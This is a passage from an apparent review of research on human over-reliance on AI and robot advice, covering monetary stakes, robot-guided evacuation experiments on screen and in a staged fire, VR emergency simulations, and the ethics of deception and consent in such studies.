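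This is the clearest evidence that a sense of danger makes people check more, because the aid and the task stayed the same and only the height changed. If real danger works the same way, experiments without danger underestimate how much people check. However, the aid in the first experiment was never wrong, so we don't know how often the extra checking would have prevented an error. The researchers also excluded the three most reliant participants, who had never checked anything. Participants found the height less frightening by the end of the session, which suggests that the effect could wear off in a job that someone does every day.

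In the same research programme, Hösterey tested whether people's stated trust explained why they relied more on a more reliable system. Only one trust measure, a single question, explained this, and only when there was a risk of falling. Trust ratings from experiments where mistakes have no consequences may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in experiments where they do.

### When money is at stake

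Money is a useful stake because participants really do gain or lose it. The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, so that following its advice would usually be a mistake.

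The first two experiments, with 314 and 310 people, involved no stakes. Without AI, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. When they could ask the AI, this fell to 6% and 3%. The first experiment used a live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the second used recorded answers.

In the other three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to have AI advice or not, and to have money at stake or not. Those with money at stake gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and saw no change if they declined to answer. Everyone also received a base payment of £0.30. In Study 2, participants read the payment rule once and rated their confidence after every question. Study 3 dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and displayed the rule with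 every question. Study 4 was the same as Study 3 except that the advice appeared automatically.

| Average without stakes → with stakes | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 812 | 843 | 853 |
| Questions on which people asked the AI, out of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | advice always shown |
| Declined to answer, no AI | 17% → 21% (n.s.) | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% (n.s.) |
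| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% → 2% (n.s.) | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Right answers, no AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% (n.s.) | 27% → 27% (n.s.) |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |

*The mark "n.s." means that the effect of stakes was not statistically significant.*

When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and gave more right answers despite having the AI. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes improved accuracy only among people with AI advice, a statistically significant interaction, so the money probably did not work just by making everyone try harder. In Study 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so those with money at stake must have rejected it more often. Some may have looked up the answer elsewhere, which the researchers did not record.

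In Study 2, by contrast, higher stakes improved accuracy by a similar amount with and without AI, and the interaction between stakes and AI was not significant. Higher stakes also raised the confidence of people without AI from 30 to 38 out of 100, but did not significantly change the confidence of people with AI, which was around 75 either way.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know". They found no significant interaction in any of the three experiments, but the standard errors mean that AI could still have weakened the effect by up to about 11 percentage points in Study 3 and seven in Study 4. The comparison also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or relative to the original share of unanswered questions. In Study 3, higher stakes raised that share by nine points without AI and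 six with it, but the rise with AI was more than four times the original share.

Even with money at stake, people with AI answered far too often. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In Study 4, participants with AI and stakes answered 14% of the questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, and declined to answer 7%. That works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions, compared with four cents for participants with stakes but no AI.

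As in the drone task, participants did not know how unreliable the advice was. Someone who thought the AI was right more often than not had good reason to answer, and raising the stakes would not have changed this. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that the amounts were also tiny, and they leave open whether larger sums or a threat to someone's reputation would have more effect. According to them, incentives also did not eliminate deference in the "cognitive surrender" experiments, where people consulted an AI that sometimes erred.

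Money had a more straightforward benefit in another experiment, where over-reliance fell as the bonus for doing a task properly rose (Vasconcelos, 2022, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*). The paper concludes that over-reliance is at least partly a strategic choice. The model of effort and stakes predicts this result.

How a payment is earned may matter as much as its size. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to classify distorted images under three payment schemes, each with a maximum payment of £1.80. One group earned six pence for any right answer. A second earned three pence for a right answer and three more if they had worked it out without the AI. A third earned three pence for a right answer and a six-pence bonus for working it out without the AI, but the bonus applied only to images where the AI was not confident. The third scheme reduced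 over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, while the second led participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy. Because the maximum payment was the same for everyone, the size of the stakes alone does not explain these results.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025) found that higher stakes could also make people rely more on wrong advice. Participants diagnosed a bone disease from pictures of imaginary creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. For 24 participants, the disease was mild and they could earn a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the other 28, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but it would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone ultimately received the full £4.50.

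The group with higher stakes took longer to decide with AI but was no more accurate, and it gave more wrong answers when the AI was wrong. Those wrong answers include mistakes people would have made without advice. A narrower measure is how often people kept a right answer when the AI disagreed. The median was 33% with higher stakes and 42% with lower stakes, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

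In the low-stakes group, an extra standard deviation of time roughly tripled the odds of keeping a right answer. Higher stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32. The product is almost exactly one, so extra time made no difference in the high-stakes group, who thought for longer and gained nothing from it. Johnson writes that people in this group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took, but the published estimates don't show that.

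Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have wanted to share responsibility with the AI. This is possible, but the experiment changed the story, the size of the bonus and the accuracy target together, so any of them could have caused the difference. A target of 90% is hard to reach alone and might by itself make people look for help. The story may have contributed little, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of five out of five. The result, from 52 participants, is a reason to take the responsibility hypothesis seriously, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments on saying "I don't know".

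General research on judgment also gives little reason to expect money to remove mistakes. In a 1999 review of experiments on financial incentives, Camerer and Hogarth found that the most common result was no change in average performance, although incentives often helped in tasks where more effort leads to a better answer. Enke and colleagues tested much larger sums in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), giving students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong, such as those that require using a base rate. Very high stakes made the students spend longer but barely improved their answers.

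Neither work tested advice from a machine. Together they suggest that higher stakes make people try harder, but that trying harder helps only if it lets them discover the mistake, as when a film fan thinks a little longer and remembers the uniform.

### When someone else would really suffer

Neither a ten-cent loss nor a simulated missile strike confronts people with stakes that are both real and serious. Experiments on moral choice have come closer, and their results give reason to doubt that people act in real situations as they do in imagined ones.

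In FeldmanHall and colleagues' *What We Say and What We Do*, from 2012, participants believed they were choosing between keeping money and sparing another person painful electric shocks. They kept more of the money than people who only imagined the choice. The gap narrowed when the researchers gave the people imagining it more details about the situation. Hypothetical choices may therefore differ from real ones partly because short vignettes leave out details, which researchers can add without harming anyone.

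In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn and colleagues had participants choose between letting five mice receive an electric shock and pressing a button to shock a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know this. They were more willing to press the button than people who answered a hypothetical version. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did with the mice, although they did predict some of their thoughts and feelings about the decision.

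This weakens Holbrook and colleagues' inference that people would be hard to sway towards harm in practice, which they based on their participants' reluctance to change "ally" to "enemy". With the mice, people were more willing to cause harm to prevent a greater harm when they thought the harm was real. A drone operator who believes a strike will save civilians is in a somewhat similar position.

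Neither experiment included advice from a machine, so they don't show whether real victims would make people follow it more or less. A person who feels the harm more keenly might check more carefully, as people did at 70 metres, but might also want to share the decision by relying on a machine's recommendation. The effect could depend on how an organisation assigns blame. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced over-reliance on automation and the resulting errors of commission. People who expect to answer for following a wrong recommendation have less reason to use it as an excuse.

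## Does a more realistic setting change the result?

One research group ran similar experiments on computer screens and in a real building with robots that guide people out of fires, which gives an unusually direct test of whether realism matters. Many people in the on-screen experiments stopped following a robot after it made a mistake, but in the main experiment in the building, with smoke in the corridor and an alarm sounding, everyone followed the robot.

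### Evacuations on a screen

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports an experiment with 235 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants used their keyboards to walk through two virtual mazes that resembled offices. Before each maze, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some robots went straight to the exit, which took about 30 seconds. Others took a roundabout route that took 90 seconds, or stopped in a corner and never reached the exit.

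In the first experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus in each maze, and the bonus began to shrink after 30 seconds. In the second, the researchers offered 129 people no bonus and asked them to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within 60 seconds.

When money was at stake, 85% of participants chose the robot for the first maze. Of those whose robot then failed, 70% chose it again, compared with 83% of those whose robot had done well, a difference that could be due to chance. In the imagined emergency, 70% chose the robot at first, and a failure had a much larger effect. About 52% chose the robot again after it failed, compared with 97% after it succeeded.

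Of the 42 people in the bonus version who went back to a failed robot, 20 did not say they trusted it, and several explained that they were curious. In the emergency version, only 10 of 31 did not say they trusted it. The researchers concluded that small bonuses are a poor way to make people feel at risk. However, they had also added arms and an emergency sign to the second robot, so the story was not the only thing that changed.

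The group's virtual office experiment is closer to the one it later ran in a real building. In Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, a robot led online participants to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour around another room. Participants then read that a fire alarm had sounded and that they would die unless they left quickly. They had 30 seconds. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the 56 people the robot had led directly, 71% followed it to the exit, compared with 24% of the 58 it had taken on a detour.

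After a detour, more people followed the robot if a speech bubble during the emergency promised better guidance "this time" or said that the robot's exit was closer. A promise to do better "next time", made before the alarm, had no significant effect. The 24% is therefore not a fixed measure of how people treat a robot that has made a mistake.

Another virtual experiment found a smaller effect. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports that 75% of participants followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit, and 60% did so if it had made an earlier mistake. A crowd running in the opposite direction reduced the rate more, from 75% to 45% when the robot had made no mistake. With both a crowd and an earlier mistake, fewer than 12% followed. When robots pointed the way from fixed positions, 27% of people followed them without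 a mistake or a crowd.

### Smoke in a real corridor

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire in a real building. Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the research. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led them to a conference room. For half of the 26 people in the main experiment, the robot went into the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one.

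Participants then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit in red, pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

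Another 16 people took part in small follow-up experiments in which the robot failed more seriously. For some, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. For others, it pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. R&D World (2016) reports that, of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions, and three left by the marked exit. Of those 37, 26 were in the main experiment, so 11 of the 16 in the follow-ups must have followed the robot. These groups are too small to show which failures matter most, but the only way the researchers found to get people to disregard the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency itself.

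| Experiment | Setting | Followed after good guidance | Followed after a robot mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bonus | screen | 83% of 30 | 70% of 60 |
| Maze with an imagined emergency | screen | 97% of 30 | 52% of 60 |
| Office with an imagined fire | screen | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Later virtual evacuation, robot leading, no crowd | screen | 75% | 60% |
| Smoke and alarm | real building | 100% of 13 | 100% of 13 |

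*The maze figures include only people who had chosen the robot for the first maze, and show how many chose it for the second.*

### What the contrast proves

Chance does not explain the difference between the on-screen office and the real building. If each person in the real building had had only a 24% chance of following a robot that had made a mistake, as in the on-screen office, the probability that all 13 would follow it would have been about one in 100 million. Thirteen people is a small sample, but 13 out of 13 is hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 75%.

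By the standards of driving research, the virtual office therefore lacked absolute validity as a guide to the staged fire. It also seems to have lacked relative validity, since the robot's mistake reduced following by 47 percentage points in the virtual office and made no difference in the staged fire. The second conclusion is less certain because everyone in the staged fire followed the robot, so the mistake could have lowered their trust without changing what they did.

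It's harder to say that realism caused the difference. *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, in The Christian Science Monitor, summarises other reasons the researchers suggested for why everyone might have followed the robot. Participants may have known they weren't in real danger. They may have followed the robot to be polite, or because they thought the experiment required it. Young university students may also trust technology more than other people do.

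The belief that the experimenters would keep everyone safe is a particular problem for the claim of overtrust. Someone who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the fire is real has little to fear from following the robot to a bad exit, but might still feel that ignoring it would be rude or could spoil the study. If that person follows the robot, they are trusting the university to keep them safe rather than trusting the robot.

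But this belief can't explain the contrast by itself. The online participants were at home and in no danger, yet most of them abandoned the robot after a detour. They had a different reason to care about the outcome, because the screen showed them a goal and a countdown. Some of those in the maze emergency compared surviving to getting a high score in a video game. A student in a smoky corridor had no such goal, and may have seen the robot as the next step of the experiment. If so, a student who felt safe would have lost the main reason to ignore the robot and would have had a social reason to follow it.

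Georgia Tech instead suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" whom people were more likely to trust under the time pressure of an emergency. Time pressure alone is an unlikely cause, since people in the virtual office had only 30 seconds and could watch the time run out. The virtual participants had also just answered a question about whether the robot had guided them well, which could have drawn their attention to its mistake, whereas the students in the building read an unrelated article before the alarm.

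The robot's physical presence may have had an effect too. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) cites an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. In the drone task, however, people changed their answers about as often for a projected robot as for a physical one. In another research group's simulated evacuation, which Wagner reviews, a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

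People may also follow the robot without considering an alternative. Wagner, Robinette and Howard warn that observers can mistake a decision for trust when the person saw no other option. In the 2016 experiment, the doorway had exit signs and participants had used it earlier, but someone who opens a door onto smoke and a brightly lit robot may not think about the way they came in. That would still be dangerous in a real fire, and better exit signs might do more to prevent it than teaching people about the limits of robots.

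The experiments therefore show that a result from an online simulation can fail badly in a physical one, but they don't show which of the many differences was responsible. In the maze experiments, adding an emergency to the story made people less willing to return to a failed robot, whereas adding smoke, an alarm and a real robot coincided with everyone following. Knowing that a setting is "more realistic" is therefore not enough to predict which way behaviour will change.

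Robinette and colleagues acknowledge they can't explain why people behaved differently in the two settings. They add that a convincing emergency is hard to simulate on a screen or in a building, so it is hard to know which setting produces responses closer to those in a real emergency.

### An active shooter in virtual reality

Virtual reality (VR), which uses a headset to surround the wearer with a simulated scene, could make an emergency feel more urgent without filling a building with smoke. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, describe a system in which participants sit in a swivel chair and walk through virtual buildings by sliding their feet in special shoes. In one version a fire breaks out, and in another a gunman attacks. Holbrook and colleagues describe the shooting scenario more fully, and its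 design addresses some of the rival explanations for the smoke experiment's results.

Participants first meet a physical robot in the laboratory. When they put on the headset, they see a copy of the same room, with the robot in the same place. They then take a virtual lift, in a part of the laboratory they have never seen, to the first of two university buildings. Starting in a copy of a room they know is real should make participants less likely to treat what follows as an unrelated game.

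In the first building, participants explore freely for two minutes while the robot follows them. It tells them they can leave by any visible exit, and later asks them to choose one and lead the way out. Participants who follow the robot past an exit during the attack can't easily claim they thought the program required it or the exit wouldn't work. The smoke experiment had no such rehearsal, and some people in it may have thought following the robot was part of their task.

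In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. These give participants reason to think it could be wrong, but don't show how often it will be. Participants then hear gunfire and screams, see someone shot dead, and watch a window shatter. A humanoid robot or a less humanlike one asks them to follow it. It gives several bad recommendations about hiding, and finally tries to lead them to a distant exit near the gunman, away from closer exits that other people have fled through.

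A further group sees the robot announce an emergency and shut down. This baseline is essential because people may hide, freeze or choose a bad exit without any advice. If 50% of people hid on their own and 60% hid when a robot told them to, the robot's advice would account for only ten percentage points. In real emergencies, many people stay where they are. Wagner notes that some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation that followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

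The baseline does not show whether following the robot was a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues count hiding on the robot's advice as overtrust because there were exits nearby. But Wagner lists active shootings among the emergencies in which people should shelter in place, and the virtual room has a large whiteboard that is an ideal hiding place, so staying behind it may be sensible. Walking past the nearer exits towards the gunman is much clearer evidence of overtrust, so the researchers would need to report the two behaviours separately.

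Participants still know that a virtual gunman can't shoot them. They learned when giving consent that the simulation might include life-threatening emergencies, so the attack is not a complete surprise. Some may follow the robot just to see what the researchers have prepared at the end of the corridor. Holbrook and colleagues have been adding suits that cause real pain when the wearer suffers a virtual injury, which would give participants a real consequence to avoid but raises an ethical problem.

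Holbrook and colleagues say that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier physical experiments, but their account doesn't include how often participants followed the robot. UC Merced's *How I AI*, an undated profile of Holbrook's laboratory, reports that over half of the participants in one VR study delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay. It doesn't give the sample size or the number of people who stayed without that instruction, so we can't tell how much of the delay the robot caused.

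According to the profile, people were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. Appearance made little difference in the drone task, where the robot only offered opinions. Appearance might matter more when a person has to walk somewhere with the robot, but that is hard to judge without the rates.

### Reacting to a danger that isn't there

VR researchers hope to produce presence, the sense of being in a virtual place. A person can feel present on a virtual ledge while knowing that the floor is solid. Overtrust researchers need to know whether presence is enough to make people act as they would in a real emergency.

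The best-known evidence comes from a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Slater and colleagues asked people to shock a virtual woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. She protested as the shocks grew stronger. Participants knew that the woman and the shocks weren't real, but those who could see and hear her tended to feel, behave and show physical stress as if both were real.

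This weakens the objection that nobody can take a simulated danger seriously. It also fits the earlier experiment at virtual heights, where people checked an automated aid more carefully when they appeared to be 70 metres up. But most of the people who could see and hear the woman still gave every shock despite their distress, and some might have refused if she had been real. So even when people show signs of stress in a simulation, they may not be making the choice they would make in real life.

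*Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between how people rate an experience and what they do in it. In the study, 28 people had to protect computer servers on a university campus from overheating and intruders, while patrolling robots sent them alerts. Half of the participants walked around the actual buildings, and the other half moved through a replica on a screen.

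People in a real building and people viewing it on a screen did not differ significantly in their performance, their trust in the robots or their sense of being there. With only 14 people in each group, however, the study was likely to detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The screen was probably less convincing than the building, so a questionnaire that found no significant difference in the sense of being there may be a poor way to tell whether a simulation feels real.

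Participants' behaviour was less similar. In the real buildings, they mostly stayed in a monitoring room, and some wanted to see intruders for themselves instead of relying on the alerts. They compared the robots to security cameras and pagers. In the replica, people patrolled more, described the robots as assistants, and expressed more confidence in them. Some of these differences may have little to do with trust, since walking between real buildings is tiring and several people in the replica complained that they moved too slowly. The researchers also knew which group each person belonged to when they analysed the interviews.

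If the difference in attitudes is genuine, the real setting made people more inclined to check, which conflicts with the evacuation results. The two groups had similar scores but, like Ana and Ben with their identical reversal rates, could still rely on a machine in different ways. The difference might appear only when a robot fails to report an intruder.

### Checking simulations against physical experiments

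Wagner argues that researchers can't assume a laboratory result will carry over to an emergency. Danger can trigger a fight-or-flight response that changes how people decide, but only if they believe the danger may be real. A robot designed around a misleading simulation could lead people into a fire. Wagner therefore wants researchers to support simulated evacuations with experiments with real robots in real buildings. Attempts to confirm the group's simulations this way have had "mixed results", Wagner reports.

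Physical experiments are too slow and expensive to test everything, so Wagner proposes trying out many factors in large simulations and then testing the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments. This is sensible if simulations at least identify which factors matter, but they may not. The robot's earlier mistake had one of the largest effects in the virtual office, so it would have been an obvious choice for a physical test, where it changed nobody's decision.

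The reverse error would be harder to notice, because researchers following this plan will drop a factor that has no effect on a screen, even if it matters in a building. They could guard against this by including a few of the dropped factors in each physical experiment. A crowd leaving in the other direction would also be worth testing, since it reduced following on the screen more than a single mistake did in the same experiment.

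Researchers can also start with a physical experiment and check whether its findings carry over to a simulation. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, filmed 14 people during a physical evacuation and used the video to build a model that predicts where a person will move next. They then tested the model on data from a similar simulated evacuation and concluded that it could help to predict behaviour in new simulations. Predicting the path of someone already moving is easier than predicting whether they will trust the robot, but the method lets researchers apply the same test to both settings.

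Physical experiments also have limits as a check on simulations. Wagner points out that volunteers know they are in an experiment, that a convincing emergency might make them panic and hurt themselves, and that news of a fake fire soon spreads around a campus. A simulation that matched the 2016 experiment perfectly would reproduce how students behave in a staged fire, which may differ from how they would behave in a real one.

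## What may researchers ethically do to make a simulation feel real?

A staged fire would be more convincing if participants didn't know they were in an experiment, but researchers generally need people's consent to study them. The rules that protect volunteers also limit how much danger, pain and false information a study can involve. These rules therefore affect who takes part and how participants behave.

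### The rules on consent, deception and distress

In the United States, committees called institutional review boards check most such studies before they begin. The boards apply the principles of the *Belmont Report* (Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, 1979). Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefits high, while justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. Researchers may withhold information only if the study couldn't work otherwise, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and they plan to explain the study afterwards where appropriate.

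The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) covers medical research, so it applies more directly to a hospital trial than to students playing a drone game. Under the declaration, participants can withdraw at any time without reprisal, and the search for knowledge can never take precedence over their rights and interests.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. They may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must also explain any deception as early as feasible and let people withdraw their data.

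Obedience studies test these rules because they pressure people to continue. Stanley Milgram reported in 1963 that his participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, as recounted in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) discuss the ethics of such experiments with robots and offer initial guidelines. Their own participants had to keep doing a very tedious task, which gave them a reason to stop without making them think they were hurting anyone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% obeyed a human in a lab coat and 46% obeyed a robot.

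Participants were free to quit at any time, but Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* reports that the experimenter prodded them to continue when they protested. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) describes a later series of experiments in which about half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Boredom does little harm, but the right to leave protects participants less if they don't feel able to use it.

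Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, may help explain why people stay in a study. They told participants that a humanoid robot was shatterproof and asked them to hit it, then stopped anyone who stood up to do it. If someone protested three times, the researchers counted this as a refusal and ended the task. Only three people refused. Of the 65 people whose interviews the researchers analysed, 37 said they didn't want to hit the robot but agreed because they thought the experiment required it. A few others had complied without thinking, which led Riddoch and Cross to ask whether such people were truly consenting.

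### What researchers show, stage and claim

Holbrook and colleagues used pictures of civilians and drone-strike damage to make the drone task's stakes feel grave. Such pictures can upset anyone, and might do more harm to a refugee or veteran who has seen these things in person. A university review board approved both experiments. Participants gave consent beforehand, and the researchers explained the study to them afterward in a debriefing. But without a comparison group that didn't see the pictures, a review board can't tell what benefit the distress brought.

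Smoke and alarms go further, because they can make people believe they are in danger. Someone who believes this could panic and fall or run into something. A staged fire also comes close to the limit set by the psychologists' code, because participants can't consent to a fire they don't expect. Whether a study goes too far depends on how much distress researchers should have foreseen. Wagner says it is hard to design an emergency that is convincing, doesn't endanger participants and will satisfy a review board.

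Researchers can compromise by asking people to consent to a range of events without telling them which will happen. Holbrook and colleagues did this with their virtual shooting, which the robot presented as a way to collect opinions on possible new campus buildings. Participants stay seated, which avoids most of the physical danger of a smoky corridor. The main remaining risk is psychological, especially for someone who has lived through a shooting. Anyone who stays in hiding leaves the attack after five minutes, and participants return to a virtual copy of the laboratory before taking off the headset. These features are part of the simulation's design, but they also keep the experience short and make the return to reality less abrupt.

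To give participants a real reason to avoid being shot, the same researchers were adding suits that stimulate the wearer's muscles and nerves through 90 electrical channels. Besides causing pain, the stimulation could be dangerous for some people, such as those with pacemakers. Holbrook and colleagues don't describe an upper limit on the pain or a way to stop it. Researchers who study pain commonly let participants set a tolerable maximum in advance and stop whenever they like, and both precautions would be sensible here.

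Combining the suit with a misleading robot creates a harder problem, because the robot leads people towards the gunman and trusting it could make them more likely to get hurt. Researchers could argue that they followed the psychologists' code if they disclosed the pain and hid only that the robot's advice was bad. But a participant could object that the bad advice increased their risk of pain, and that they never agreed to this. Researchers could avoid the dispute by having each person agree beforehand to the most pain the simulation could deliver, whatever the robot advised.

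*Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016) cites surveys in which researchers and participants considered lies less acceptable than omissions. The drone task involved both. The researchers had the robot falsely claim that it could process images, which seems comparatively harmless, and they did not tell participants that its opinions were random.

The lie gave participants a reason to listen to the robot, but a real program that read the symbols badly might have given them one without deception. The film quiz described earlier similarly used a real language model's mistakes. The researchers would have had less control over when the robot disagreed, though they could have recorded the program's answers in advance. If such a design would work, it is harder to argue that deception is necessary.

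Lying about a robot's ability can also do harm after the session if people leave trusting robots too much. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues warn that this can happen when a hidden person operates the robot. They add that review boards focus on physical safety and simple psychological harms, while researchers still know little about longer-term effects such as overtrust. In *Reimagining Informed Consent in Human-Robot Interaction*, Rosén and Geiskkovitch also list overtrust among the risks of social robots, and note criticism that current consent practices overlook the complexities of dealing with robots.

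A careful debriefing can correct some of these beliefs. After one experiment in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020), participants read that the robot's apparent agency might differ from its true capabilities. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) revealed a chatbot's hidden conversational strategies in stages during an interview, then let participants withdraw their data. A language model can also mislead people without anyone planning it, so *See You Later, Alligator* (2025) recommends warning participants in the debriefing that a robot's answers may have been inaccurate.

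### How the limits affect the results

Each of these limits can make people in a study seem more or less inclined to follow bad advice than they would be in practice.

| Limit | Probable error in the measured rate of following wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Participants know that nobody will die | too high if they can check the advice, otherwise unknown |
| Participants feel obliged to the researchers | too high |
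| Researchers exclude people, or distressed people withdraw | depends on who is missing |
| Debriefed participants warn others | too low if they reveal that the machine is wrong |
| Researchers keep out professionals with traumatic experience | unknown |

An honest consent process can't leave people believing that they may die. The virtual-heights experiment suggests that removing the danger makes people check less, and so miss more of a machine's errors. But in a task like the drone simulation, where people have nothing to check, removing the danger could reduce over-reliance. Frightened people might be more willing to follow anyone who seems to know what to do, in which case a safe simulation would underestimate how much people over-rely on AI in real danger.

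The sense of obligation that Riddoch and Cross found probably makes people follow a machine more in a study than they would outside it. One of their participants said they would have refused to hit the robot in someone's home. Studies may overestimate reliance less for jobs with a strict hierarchy, since nurses and soldiers also feel pressure to do as they are told.

Excluding data can bias a result in either direction. Holbrook and colleagues discarded ten of 145 laboratory sessions because of technical faults, which probably had little to do with how much those participants trusted the robot. Other exclusions are more closely related to the behaviour being studied. In the first study in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), a human or robot coach urged people to keep practising a difficult search task after they had asked to stop. Of the 74 participants, the researchers excluded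 five who recognised Milgram's prompts, two with extreme results and seven who didn't finish within the hour. Those who recognised the prompts might have resisted the coach because they knew what the prompts were for, so excluding them could raise the measured compliance. Those who didn't finish may have included people who kept practising for an especially long time, and excluding such people would lower it.

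Researchers can calculate how much the missing people could change the result. If a share *x* of participants is missing and a share *r* of the rest follow the machine, the rate for everyone lies between (1 − *x*)*r* and (1 − *x*)*r* + *x*. Suppose that 30 of the 60 remaining participants had followed the machine, a rate of 50%. The rate among all 74 would then have been between 41%, if none of the 14 missing people had followed it, and 59%, if all of them had.

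The same calculation works for people who withdraw because a simulation upsets them, as long as the researchers report how many withdrew. In a staged fire, however, a participant who quits the experiment in fright and leaves by the nearest exit looks exactly like one who has decided not to trust the robot. Researchers could tell the two apart only by interviewing them afterwards.

Debriefed participants may warn people who haven't taken part yet. Wagner recommends running staged emergencies over only a few days and nights to limit such rumours. Suppose that 60% of unsuspecting people would follow a faulty robot, but only 10% of those who have heard that it is faulty. If a fifth of the participants have heard, the measured rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. The effect is less predictable if people have heard only that the fire is fake, since they might then follow the robot out of politeness.

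Deception can also make participants suspicious of studies that involve none, and people who expect tricks may behave differently. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* gives this as the main reason economists generally forbid deception. Six of Riddoch and Cross's participants wondered whether the instruction to hit the robot was a joke, four thought it might be a test of their morality, and three thought of Milgram. People who expect a trick will probably be less willing to follow a machine, but those who think the situation is a joke may play along.

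To avoid harming people with traumatic experience, researchers may exclude a paramedic who has treated shooting victims or a veteran who has seen a drone strike. The remaining professionals then have less experience of the events being simulated. Those excluded might be quicker to question a bad recommendation, or the stress might make them rely on it more. The World Medical Association's declaration requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding people in vulnerable situations against the harms of including them. Researchers could include more of them by offering a version without the most disturbing images.

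### Why researchers can't plant errors in patient care

Giving clinicians bad advice while they treat real patients would be the most direct way to test whether they follow it, but researchers can't knowingly do this because the patients would bear the risk and gain nothing. A clinical trial can randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI system if there is genuine uncertainty about which is better. There is no such uncertainty about advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong.

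A clinician's consent isn't enough to justify giving them false advice about a real patient, because the patient is the one who could be harmed. Few patients would agree to it, and a clinician who had been warned would be on guard. Researchers could correct the advice before treatment began, but the correction might come too late or fail to change the clinician's mind. Clinicians who learned that the system sometimes gave false advice on purpose might also start to ignore it when it was right. Airport operators can insert fictional threats into real scans because missing one harms nobody, but a false all-clear for a real tumour could lead to a patient's death.

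Researchers therefore study planted errors mainly in simulations, including those that use old cases. In live care, they can study only the errors that systems make on their own, which may be rare. In the drone task, each participant heard roughly six wrong opinions in 12 trials. A clinician whose system errs once in 100 cases would encounter six errors in about 600 cases, and might never find out which six were wrong.

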